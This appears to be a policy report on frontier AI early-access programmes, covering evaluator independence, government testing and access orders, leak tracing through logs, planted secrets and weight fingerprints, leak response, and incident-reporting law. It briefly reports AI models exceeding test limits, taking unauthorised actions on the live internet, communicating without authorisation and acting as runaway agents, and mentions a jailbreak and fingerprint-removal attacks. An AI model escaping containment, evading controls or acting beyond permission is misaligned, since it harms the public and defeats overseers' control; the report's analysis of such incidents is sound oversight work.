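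Anthropic used a broader version of this argument to defend its redactions in November. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up, which would increase the risks that worried METR. That may well be right, but the safety and commercial reasons both favour the same redactions, so an outsider cannot tell which one decided them.

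### The argument against it

Critics point to the developer's incentives. A company gains from a favourable report, and Anthropic was preparing to go public when METR published in November. The company also chooses the evaluator, agrees to the questions and decides what to redact. If readers cannot tell whether a redaction protects a secret or avoids embarrassment, the developer can choose which findings they see. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues on these grounds that OpenAI's four assessors are not truly independent.

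The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October reached a similar conclusion, saying that the new arrangements made it easy for OpenAI to hide things. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved in the Hugging Face report. They are hardly neutral, but they know better than most people what an outside investigator could miss.

METR's record counts against the strongest form of this argument. Besides its criticism in November, METR (2026) said that several supporting claims in an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6 were weak without further analysis, although it agreed with the overall conclusion. Developers have evidently allowed some unwelcome findings to be published. But they can also influence the result much earlier, when they and the evaluator agree on the scope. If that scope excludes whether an incident was part of a pattern, the evaluator will have no finding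 on that question, even if the developer redacts nothing.

An evaluator that depends on a developer's help may also be more cautious, even if the developer redacts nothing. METR takes no payment from the developers it assesses, but the Hugging Face investigators used about $400,000 of free API credits in six days, and OpenAI raised their usage limits so they could get through the material. An evaluator that will need such help again has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

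Direct payment creates a more obvious conflict of interest. Constantin reports that Anthropic will pay at least $1 billion over five years to the consulting firm Accenture, which will evaluate its models and is also the largest user of its coding tool. Anthropic said that the money should come from pooled or government funds, but neither yet exists. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for such a pool, to which the leading developers would all contribute. A pool would solve only part of the problem, because each developer would still control access to its models.

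### Terms that answer both sides

Agreeing on publication rights in advance addresses most of the critics' objections while keeping the access that confidentiality makes possible. The agreement can let the developer remove evidence on a few specified grounds, such as trade secrets, personal data and instructions for causing harm, but must not let it remove conclusions. A deadline for requesting redactions of, say, ten working days would stop the developer from delaying an awkward report until after launch.

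Similar terms have worked with several companies at once. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside these companies could escape control. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to METR's explanation, which is reproduced in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR also stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

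Limiting the grounds for redaction helps only if someone independent can check how the developer applies them. METR (2025) did this for an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. It compared the redactions with Anthropic's stated reasons and found the redactions justified on balance. Under OpenAI's terms, Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the foundation's committee. That committee is still part of the OpenAI organisation, so an outside referee who could read the full text would be better.

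The evaluator should also be free to publish which questions and data the developer refused. Transluce has this right for access requests. Publishing refusals can help readers notice when an evaluation's scope leaves out the most embarrassing subject.

Two published, voluntary standards now cover some of the terms of evaluators' access. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions, and Transluce will use it to document the terms of its work at OpenAI. In October 2026, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose any redactions and limits on their access.

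The EU's code of practice has more official weight, but it calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators and does not settle what that means in practice. Transluce's six weeks would exceed the code's guideline of 20 business days. The six days at OpenAI would fall well short, although the guideline is not quite meant for incident investigations.

### Security at the evaluator

An evaluator with deeper access holds more confidential information that could leak, so developers have good reason to ask about its security. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March 2026. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes that the attackers reached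 nothing sensitive.

Evaluators can also lose control of the model. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had exceeded the intended limits of tests at two outside partners. Anthropic's four incidents all happened in tests built by a single partner, which had mistakenly left an internet connection open. Partners must now meet Anthropic's requirements before running pre-release models without the usual safeguards against hacking.

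These were failures to contain a model and did not disclose any secrets. They justify strict rules about networks and accounts, but not control over what the evaluator writes. It makes sense to put the security rules in a separate schedule, so that a developer cannot respond to an unwelcome report by tightening the terms on publication.

### Governments as testers

A government tester can be useful without publishing anything, because it can take its findings to officials with the power to act. Developers can more easily trust such a tester with hazardous details, but the public may learn less. Governments have also said less than METR about the terms of their access. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it worked with the American and British institutes as well as private testers, and that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints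 and the final launch candidates.

The UK AI Security Institute publishes some unwelcome findings. On 4 August 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The report was embarrassing for both Anthropic and the institute, which had deliberately connected the model to the internet.

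CAISI works with developers under voluntary agreements, but it is part of the American government, which, unlike a private evaluator, can restrict a model. So a developer that lets CAISI test an unreleased model has to consider what officials might do with the results.

### Governments as gatekeepers

On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, to two models it had already launched, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government issued the order under export control powers and that it covered even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to ensure compliance.

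The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It also said that the American government, the British institute and several private organisations had helped test the safeguards before launch, and that nobody had found a method that defeated them broadly. This is Anthropic's account, and the government may have known something it did not share.

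Two days later, more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban. They argued that the ban had taken the best models away from the people who defend computer systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). A lawyer quoted anonymously in the same article feared that, in the longer term, developers might stop volunteering their models for government tests if they thought inaccurate results could lead to such drastic action.

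Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access. It is unclear when the restriction ended or on what conditions. Anthropic later counted a successor, Claude Mythos 5.1, among its production models, so the restriction did not keep this line of models off the market permanently.

Later in June, the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first as a limited preview for a small group of partners, according to The Information. Altman told employees in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly available by the time the Hugging Face investigators published their report in late August.

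This was a request, whereas Anthropic had received an order. But a developer that had just watched a rival switch off two models would have found it hard to refuse. In an early-access programme, government testers normally receive a model on the developer's terms, but here officials helped decide who else could have it.

Both cases affect how a developer should run its programme. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A developer that already knows which accounts belong to foreign nationals might be able to suspend only those, but collecting this information creates a privacy problem. Read literally, the June directive also barred the British government's testers from a model whose safeguards they had helped to examine.

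Customer-by-customer approval also requires the developer to tell the government who its customers are. Some early customers treat their participation as confidential, and a mutual NDA might forbid the developer to name them. The agreement should allow the developer to name a customer to a government that reviews access. It should also state that access may end without notice if a government orders it, and specify who bears the cost of work the customer then cannot finish.

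## Tracing a leak to its source

A developer that can trace a leak knows which partner to cut off and whom, if anyone, to sue. The evidence depends on what leaked. Logs can show which account used a model, and small differences between copies of a document can show whose copy reached a journalist. A fingerprint, a hidden mark in the weights, can show whose copy of a model is circulating online. The developer has to set up nearly all of these methods before it shares anything.

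### Logs and planted secrets

A leak of access usually leaves the most evidence, because every request goes through machines that the developer or a known partner controls. An account that is active in two distant cities at once suggests a shared or stolen login, although software that disguises a user's location can produce the same pattern.

A log shows which account was used but not who was using it. In the Mythos case, the credentials belonged to a contractor, according to The Decoder, but a group used them. A login that an employee lent to a friend can also look the same in the log as a stolen one.

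If the developer logs the model's answers too, it may be able to trace a leaked screenshot. Models normally generate text partly at random, so two people who ask the same question rarely get the same long answer. Searching the logs for one distinctive sentence can lead the developer to a single request. This won't work if the leaker paraphrased the answer. If a partner has built the model into its own product, the developer may see only the partner's account and will need the partner's logs as well.

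Planted secrets can narrow down where in a chain of companies a leak happened. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes the Dragos experiment, which used them to test inference providers. Each secret went to one provider in one request, so anyone who used it revealed which route the prompt had taken, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*. Moore also sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers and compared which secrets people later used. A provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before the model ran, so Moore concluded that somebody was copying data where requests entered the provider's systems.

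A developer could put a different fake key in the technical notes it sends to each partner. The key can belong to an empty account, and *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Dragos's did. If someone uses a key, the developer learns which partner's notes it came from, but not how many people had the notes before then. According to Cybernews, one of Dragos's planted links surfaced in an internal company chat in China, and others received visits months after a single request. A partner may therefore still have leaked its notes even if nobody uses its key for the first few weeks.

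### Differences planted in documents

Leaks of information are harder to trace, because people can pass on a fact in conversation without leaving a record. The developer can start by listing everyone who could have known it. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relays a report that OpenAI's security team gives news stories about the company to a version of ChatGPT with access to internal documents, Slack messages and emails. The system finds files and channels containing the published information and shows who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. Most people on such a list will be innocent, and a developer can't normally search its partners' messages.

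A developer can narrow down who leaked a document by giving each recipient a slightly different version and recording who got which. If six sentences each have two possible wordings, there are 2⁶ = 64 versions. An article that quotes three of those sentences would match eight of them.

Journalists often paraphrase, which removes differences in wording between partners' copies. A different code name for each partner is more likely to survive paraphrasing, and it misleads nobody. Planting false technical figures is a bad idea because an engineer might write software that relies on them. True technical figures can't identify the source of a leak, because they have to be the same for every partner. When the design of gpt-oss leaked, for instance, the number of layers could not have shown which launch partner had revealed it.

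Two versions of a document may also differ for reasons unrelated to tracing a leak. Two drafts about Mythos used different names for the same model, but according to The Decoder, Anthropic was apparently choosing between the names and had exposed both drafts itself. An investigator who assumed the names were planted to identify a leaker would have been mistaken, because there was no leaker.

### How a fingerprint in the weights works

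Once somebody posts a model file online, the developer has no log of who downloads or runs it. The simplest mark for tracing a leak is an identifier in an accompanying file, which Meta reportedly used for LLaMA, but this works only if the leaker overlooks it. A mark in the weights themselves is copied whenever the model is copied.

Researchers call marks that identify a model both fingerprints and watermarks, and the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) treats a watermark in the weights as one kind of fingerprint. A mark can show which recipient's copy leaked only if it is different in each copy, though a mark shared by every copy can still prove that the model belongs to the developer.

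One method trains each copy to give set answers to secret prompts. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, tested it on Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. They had a language model write ordinary-looking sentence openings as the secret prompts. For each prompt, they ranked Llama's possible next tokens by probability and skipped the most likely ones, which together accounted for 80% of the probability. They then picked the answer at random from the next three in the ranking.

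One prompt was "Proteins are the building blocks of life, and they play a vital role". The set answer began "as enzymes", which makes sense but is less common than a phrase beginning with "in". The researchers trained the model until it gave the set answers, and limited the damage from this training by mixing in ordinary text and keeping the weights close to their original values. To test a leaked copy, the developer sends it the secret prompts and compares the copy's answers with each recipient's list.

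Another method alters the weights in a recognisable pattern. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) presents a version designed for models that are divided into experts, such as gpt-oss. In these models, a component called a router chooses which experts process each token. Liu, Shin and Wang gave each copy a 16-digit serial number with four possible values per digit, which allows about 4.3 billion (4¹⁶) different numbers.

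The developer trains 64 small adjustments to the weights once, one for each possible value of each digit, and adds the 16 that match a recipient's serial number to that recipient's copy. A secret phrase for each digit makes the router choose a particular expert, and the choice reveals the digit's value. A developer that has the leaked file can also read the digits directly from the weights. If somebody is running the model behind an API, the developer can infer the digits from the model's answers to 128 requests. The API method recovered the complete serial number in 234 of 240 trials.

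Computing time should not stop a developer from marking each copy. For two of the smaller models, training all the adjustments took one to two hours on a single chip, and each new copy then took a few seconds to make.

| | Nasery and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3.1-8B for the main tests | Five models with about 7 to 31 billion weights |
| Size of the mark | Up to 24,576 secret prompts | A 16-digit serial number; up to 10,000 recipients |
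| Effect on quality | No significant drop on a general benchmark | 96.9% of the original accuracy kept, on average |
| After quantisation | Not tested | All digits readable from the weights at 3 bits; at least 84% from outputs at 4 bits |
| After further training | 77% of 1,024 answers survived; over 60% of 8,192 | At least 98% of digits readable |

Quality changed more in some models than it did on average. One of the models that Liu and colleagues marked fell from 45.7% to 38.3% on a reading test, while another rose from 63.8% to 67.3%. Protecting quality can make the mark less durable. With 1,024 prompts, the safeguards used by Nasery and colleagues raised the benchmark score from 58.0 to 61.1 but reduced the share of answers that survived further training from 97% to 77%.

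A leaker may well post a quantised copy of a model because it is smaller, and fingerprinting methods vary in how well they survive quantisation. *SIF* (2026) tested a fingerprint on a model that reads images as well as text, and found a match rate of 89% after quantisation to 8 bits but 49% at 4 bits. A developer should therefore test its own fingerprint at 4 bits before relying on it. The developer can also spread one code over many prompts, so that losing some answers doesn't destroy the code. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) used this approach and recovered every fingerprint after further training.

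### The chance of a false match

A partial match can still be strong evidence if unrelated models rarely give the set answers. Suppose a developer tests a suspect model with ten secret prompts, and an unrelated model has a 1% chance of giving each set answer. If the prompts are independent, the chance of at least eight matches is

45 × 0.01⁸ × 0.99² + 10 × 0.01⁹ × 0.99 + 0.01¹⁰ ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁵

or about 4 in 10¹⁵. The numbers 45 and 10 count the ways to choose which eight or nine prompts match.

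The 1% figure is realistic. In the Llama tests, the unmarked model gave each set answer with an average probability of 1.4%, which would raise the chance of a false match to about 6 in 10¹⁴. Most unrelated models had a probability below 10% of giving the set answer on most prompts. Even at 10% for every prompt, eight matches would happen by accident only about four times in ten million.

The bigger problem is that the prompts may not be independent. If a suspect model gives one set answer by accident, it may be more likely to give the others, because it learned from the same texts or descends from the same earlier model. Suppose one suspect in 1,000 is related in a way that gives it a 50% chance of matching each prompt. Such a model would match at least eight of the ten about 5.5% of the time. The overall chance of a false match would then be about 1 in 18,000, more than ten billion times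 higher than the first calculation suggests. (The one in 1,000 and the 50% are invented.)

Choosing the answers at random largely solves this. Nasery and colleagues picked each answer from three candidates, so a model that has learned nothing from the marked copy has at most a one in three chance of giving it, whatever its ancestry. Even at one in three, the chance of eight accidental matches out of ten is about 1 in 300, and the chance of 80 out of 100 is below 1 in 10¹⁸. A developer that may have to defend a match in court should therefore use at least 100 prompts, and should also test them on the unmarked original and its closest relatives.

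Before sharing the model, the developer should give a dated list of the prompts to an independent third party. Otherwise, an accused partner could argue that the developer chose the prompts after seeing how the leaked model behaved. The developer should also keep some prompts unused, because each test may reveal its prompt to whoever runs the suspect model.

### Deliberate removal and recipients who compare copies

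A fingerprint that survives ordinary quantisation and training may still fail against someone determined to defeat it. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that evaded ten recently published schemes while keeping the model useful. The paper assumes that the developer can only query the suspect model through an API. A developer has a better chance if the weights are online, because it can inspect them directly. The newer scheme by Liu and colleagues resisted most of the deliberate attacks in their own tests.

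Recipients may also discover the marks by comparing their copies and looking for differences. To counter this, a developer can give some of the same marks to several recipients, in random combinations, so that a small group's copies still have some marks in common. In simulations with 2,048 recipients, three of whom conspired, this method almost always identified at least one of the three when each copy contained about 500 secret prompts.

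Liu and colleagues tested one form of such cooperation. With 100 recipients, their 16-digit scheme correctly identified every member of groups of up to 20. With 10,000 recipients, the limit fell to five because different groups became harder to tell apart. Most early-access programmes have far fewer than 10,000 recipients, and a conspiracy between several companies seems much less likely than a leak by one employee.

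Fingerprints probably work best against people who post a model on impulse, because a skilled thief may remove the fingerprint or never publish the file. A missing fingerprint doesn't clear the partners, since the leaked file could be either an altered copy of theirs or the developer's unmarked original.

### Why a match identifies a firm and not a person

A fingerprint shows whose copy leaked, but not who leaked it. If 20 engineers at an inference provider use the same file, the mark is the same whichever of them leaked it. It is also the same if a subcontractor or an intruder took the file from the provider's server. The developer's own staff may have had access to that copy too.

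A clerical error may be a more likely cause of blaming the wrong partner than a chance match. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody sent two partners each other's copies, that is far higher than a false-match probability of 4 in 10¹⁵. The developer can reduce the risk of a mix-up by testing the mark in each copy after delivery, before any leak occurs.

To trace a leak beyond the partner firm to a person, the developer needs the firm's records of who opened or copied the file. The firm has an interest in what these records show, so the developer is safer collecting them regularly than asking for them after a leak. Giving each engineer a separate copy would be easy, but it helps little if they all work on one shared server.

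A public mention of a watermark establishes little about whether a company can trace a leak. After the miqu leak, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the leaked copy "quantised (and watermarked)", according to VentureBeat. He did not say whether each customer's copy had a different mark, or whether Mistral had read the mark in the leaked file. If all the copies had the same mark, it could have shown only that the model was Mistral's, not whose copy had leaked.

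Mistral attributed the leak to a customer within days, which is consistent with each customer's copy having a separate mark. But Mistral had given the model to only a few customers and could have asked them. Even a separate mark would not have revealed that the leaker was an over-enthusiastic employee, so Mistral probably had other evidence, such as a confession or the customer's own inquiry. The Miqu leak therefore does not prove that fingerprinting can identify a leaker.

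### Separate copies and the exact file

Fingerprinting conflicts with preparations for an open-weight launch. A developer needs differently marked copies to trace a leak, but inference providers need to test the exact file that the public will download, which is one reason to freeze that file early. Marking changes the model slightly. In tests by Liu and colleagues, marked copies chose the same experts as the original about 94–95% of the time on ordinary text.

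That may be close enough for most users, but it makes faults harder to find. If a provider's copy scores a few points below the developer's own API, either the mark or the provider's software could be the cause. Two providers comparing their results will have the same problem, because their copies also differ from each other.

A reasonable compromise is to send marked copies first and the final file shortly before launch. With an 11-day gap like Kimi K3's, partners could write and tune their software on marked copies for eight days, then receive the final file for the last three. That would leave time to run Moonshot's 15-hour set of checks, fix a fault and run the checks again. The developer could send the final file only to partners whose marked copies had passed.

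During those three days the developer would have to rely on download records and the partners' logs to trace a leak. But a leak that close to the release would do an open-weight developer little harm. Sending out the exact file may also weaken the marks in the earlier copies, since Liu and colleagues assume that only the developer has the unmarked model. Any checkpoint the developer never intends to publish should stay marked.

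A closed-weight developer can avoid most of this conflict because it has no public weights that its partners' copies must match. It can permanently leave a different mark in each hosting partner's copy, as long as it runs its quality and safety tests on every marked copy and gives each partner the results for its own copy to compare against.

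## Responding to a leak

When a developer discovers a leak, it usually has to act before it knows who was responsible, because a stolen login keeps working and a posted file keeps spreading while staff investigate. The developer should first stop further losses, then save the evidence, and leave blame until later. How to stop further losses depends on whether the leak involved weights, access or information.

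### The first hours

If a file said to be the model is online, the developer should download it to an isolated machine and check whether it is genuine. An exact copy of a partner's file has the same checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents. A quantised copy has a different checksum, so staff would have to compare the weights directly or look for a fingerprint. If somebody claims to be using the model, the developer can ask for a sample answer and search its logs for that answer. If only a name or release date has leaked, staff should still find out how the person who shared it learned it, because it may have come from an account that is still open.

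Delays inside the company can be harmful. According to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress from Texas, an OpenAI team noticed its models' unauthorised communication as early as late May 2026, but nobody alerted more senior staff to its significance. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July. That case involved runaway agents rather than a leak, but an engineer who sees a strange login may hesitate in the same way. A developer should name someone who can suspend an account or a whole programme at any hour without calling a meeting. That person should also record when staff discovered the leak, since some legal deadlines start then.

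Cutting off access matters most when outsiders are using a model on machines the developer controls. The developer should suspend the account, cancel its keys and end any open sessions, because a session can stay open after a password change. It should not delete the account, because doing so might erase the records. If it cannot tell which account the outsiders are using, it may have to switch the model off for everyone. The developer cannot switch off leaked weights, but it can still disable the download links and stop the suspected partner from getting newer checkpoints.

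Security teams sometimes leave an intruder's access open for a while to learn more about them. This is hard to justify for a model with dangerous abilities, since the intruder can do more harm or save more outputs in the meantime.

Evidence can disappear within days, so the developer should copy its own logs before they expire and ask the partner in writing to keep its logs too. If a file has been posted online, the developer should save the page, the uploader's name, the time and the file itself. Before asking a website to remove the file, it should ask the site to keep the uploader's account records.

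### Partners, statements and copies

The developer should first contact the partner whose account or copy seems to be involved, preferably through its head of security rather than the project team, because the leaker may be on the team. The other partners need to know what got out, whether the embargo still holds and what to tell journalists. They do not need the name of the suspected firm, which may be innocent. If the leak came through a contractor, the developer should ask whether other partners use the same one.

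Deciding whether to confirm a leak publicly is hard. Denying it achieves little once people can run the leaked weights and judge the results. Confirming it lets the developer explain that the file is old or lacks safeguards, but attackers also learn that the file is worth downloading. A developer can often decline to comment on a leaked name or date. If outsiders had access to a model, it is most useful for the developer to state when that access ended and what it still does not know.

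The statement also has to be accurate. California's SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. A press officer who declares a leaked model harmless before anyone has checked may not qualify for that exception.

Requests to remove copies work best in the first few hours, when fewer people have the file. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who has it has a 5% chance of uploading it again after a takedown. The chance that at least one does so is about 40% if ten people have it (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and over 99% if 100 people do. Later requests can still keep the model off large websites and commercial hosting services, which have more to lose than an anonymous user. They may also help show that the developer tried to protect its trade secret.

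The developer usually takes legal action against the recipient later, because it first needs to find out who leaked the model and whether they did so deliberately. The main exception is seeking an urgent court order, for example when a departing employee still has the only known copy.

The developer must then decide whether to change its release plans. An open-weight developer that has finished its safety tests might publish early, so that people download the final file instead of the leaked one. If the tests are unfinished, it can still withhold the official version, though this will not stop people from using the leaked copy if they have it. If access to a closed-weight model leaks, the developer should pause early access until it has fixed the fault, but it may still be able to launch on time. If only the model's name leaks, the developer rarely has good reason to change the launch date.

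The order of work differs for each kind of leak:

| Step | Weights | Access | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check the file; close download links | Suspend the account, or the model if necessary | Close the exposed page or menu |
| 2 | Request removal within hours, after saving the page and file | Copy the logs; look for other affected accounts | Save the record of who opened the page |
| 3 | Notify partners | Notify the contractor and other partners | Tell partners whether the embargo still holds |
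| 4 | Confirm, and explain what the file is | Say when access ended and what remains unknown | Confirm only what is already obvious, or decline to comment |
| 5 | Trace the copy and consider legal action | Find out whether someone shared or stole the login | Correct the mistake, or trace the source |
| 6 | Consider publishing early or withholding the official version | Reopen access after fixing the fault | Usually keep the date |

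### What developers' responses achieved

OpenAI's response to the Sora leak is the clearest success, because suspending the programme ended the leak within hours. Testers who took no part in the protest also lost access, but few people depended on the service. OpenAI launched Sora on 9 December 2024, 13 days after the leak, so the pause cannot have delayed the product much.

Meta's takedown requests did very little to contain the LLaMA leak, since the torrents kept working. GitHub took down a project with a script for downloading the weights, and this removal may have made the model slightly harder for casual users to get.

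Mistral apparently did not try to remove miqu. Instead, somebody proposed an edit to the model's Hugging Face page, titled *Might consider attribution*. Press reports say the poster was Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, and the replies support that, since they address the account arthurmensch. Many users praised his good humour, and several asked him to publish the unquantised original now that the model had leaked. One objected that miqu was a stolen early-access model and that Mistral owed users nothing.

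A removal request would probably have failed. When one user in another discussion on the same page, *Ethical issue(s)*, asked for the model's removal out of respect for Mistral, others replied that they would upload it again or share it by torrent. Mistral did not stop the model from spreading by confirming the leak, but it ended the speculation about where the model came from and let people know that it was an old one. This relaxed approach suited Mistral, which had already moved on to better models, but it would be a poor example for a developer whose newest weights had leaked.

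Anthropic closed public access to its drafts about Mythos, which stopped further downloads, but journalists already knew the contents. Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing the model. This was probably sensible, since the launch 12 days later would have contradicted a denial.

It is less clear what Anthropic achieved after a group of outsiders gained access to Mythos in April. Two days after Bloomberg reported that the group still had access, Quiroz-Gutierrez repeated the claim. Anthropic may have closed the account within minutes of learning about it, but it does not appear to have said so. In statements such as the one in CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, the company reassured customers that the problem was limited to a vendor but did not tell them whether it was over.

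### When the law requires a report

California, New York and the European Union have rules on reporting serious AI incidents. These rules focus mainly on harm, so a developer may not have to report a major leak.

California's law applies to "frontier models", which it defines as general models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model whose weights have reportedly leaked, so even that leak would not have counted. The text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

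- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident);
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

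The developer must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But the 24-hour deadline also applies only to a "critical safety incident". Read literally, it does not cover stolen weights that are likely to injure someone soon but have not yet done so.

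A fall in the developer's own share price would not count toward the $1 billion threshold. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill excludes lost equity value, as does New York's law. The damage must also come from something the model does, such as an unsupervised cyberattack, so the value of the stolen file would not count by itself.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four categories. Developers must report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of concluding that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. The state can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to report, and up to $3 million for each later violation. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

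The EU rules are less precise. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. The law firm OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* defines these to include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights, but its list comes from draft guidance on high-risk AI systems, which have a separate reporting duty. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

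The EU AI Office's voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025) gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights". The deadline is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death. Signatories must then send an update every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

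The code is unclear on whether a signatory must report stolen weights when no harm follows. It names the theft of weights, but gives the AI Act's definitions priority. Recital 115, part of the Act's preamble, refers to incidents caused by developing or using the model, and a person who copies a file has not necessarily used the model. A cautious signatory should still report within five days, since it can list missing information as unknown. The European Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

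The table shows how these rules apply to two cases. In one, weights appear online and nobody knows of any harm. In the other, outsiders use a model through a contractor's login but do nothing harmful and never get the weights. In both cases, the model is large enough for each law to apply.

| Rules | Deadline and recipient | Leaked weights, no known harm | Harmless use through a contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
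| California's SB 53 | 15 days, Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours for imminent danger, a suitable authority | No duty | No duty |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | 72 hours, Department of Financial Services; 24 hours for imminent danger, a suitable authority | No duty | No duty |
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay, AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Probably no duty until harm follows | Probably no duty |
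| EU code, for signatories | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, same recipients | Unclear; safer to report | Probably no duty unless the breach counts as serious |

Later events could change whether a leak must be reported. If criminals used leaked weights in an attack that injured somebody, California's reporting duty would probably apply. In draft guidance on high-risk systems, the European Commission (2025) accepts that an incident can cause harm indirectly. A developer should therefore keep looking for harm after a leak, even if it has nothing to report on the first day.

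California law is less clear about whether a developer must report harmful use through a contractor's login. Suppose the outsiders used the model to attack a hospital and one patient was injured. They would have sent requests to the model without accessing its weights, and one injury is far from a catastrophe. So the developer might have to report the attack only if it had "lost control" of the model, and the law does not explain whether a stolen login counts.

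A developer with no duty to report a leak can still report it voluntarily. If the model could help attackers, a prompt warning to government testers would give officials time to prepare. The developer should first ask how the authority will protect the details, because California's exemption from public records requests covers reports of critical safety incidents and may not cover a voluntary report about something less serious. Leaked logs that contain personal data can also fall under data protection law. Article 55, in the wording reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires adequate cybersecurity for the model, so even a leak that is not reportable could be evidence that the developer's security was inadequate.

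### How officials have reacted

American officials have responded to leaks mainly by writing letters. Two senators wrote to Meta about LLaMA in June 2023, but the letter had no obvious effect on the company's policy, since Meta released Llama 2 to the public the following month.

In April 2026, Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic about leaks of its source code. Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026) reports that he feared the United States would lose a national security advantage if others replicated Claude. He also worried that attackers would use the forthcoming Mythos model, and asked why Anthropic had weakened some of its internal safety rules. Axios published its story five days before the Mythos launch, so the letter was not a response to the outsiders' access.

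No public inquiry or new rule seems to have followed directly from that access. The executive order on voluntary government access to models came in June, but nothing public links it to the April incident. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

A suspected leak may have contributed to the government's order of 12 June against Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites an unnamed person who said that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. The evidence for this is weak. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) notes that it was unclear how officials came to suspect this. Anthropic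 said that the White House had not mentioned Chinese access in their conversations. No report connects the suspected group with the Discord users.

The two sides also disagreed about the jailbreak Amazon had found. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026). In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic had said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

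The restrictions lasted 18 days. Five senators described the events in a letter published by the Office of Sen. Gillibrand (2026) on 3 August. Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The government let a defined set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June.

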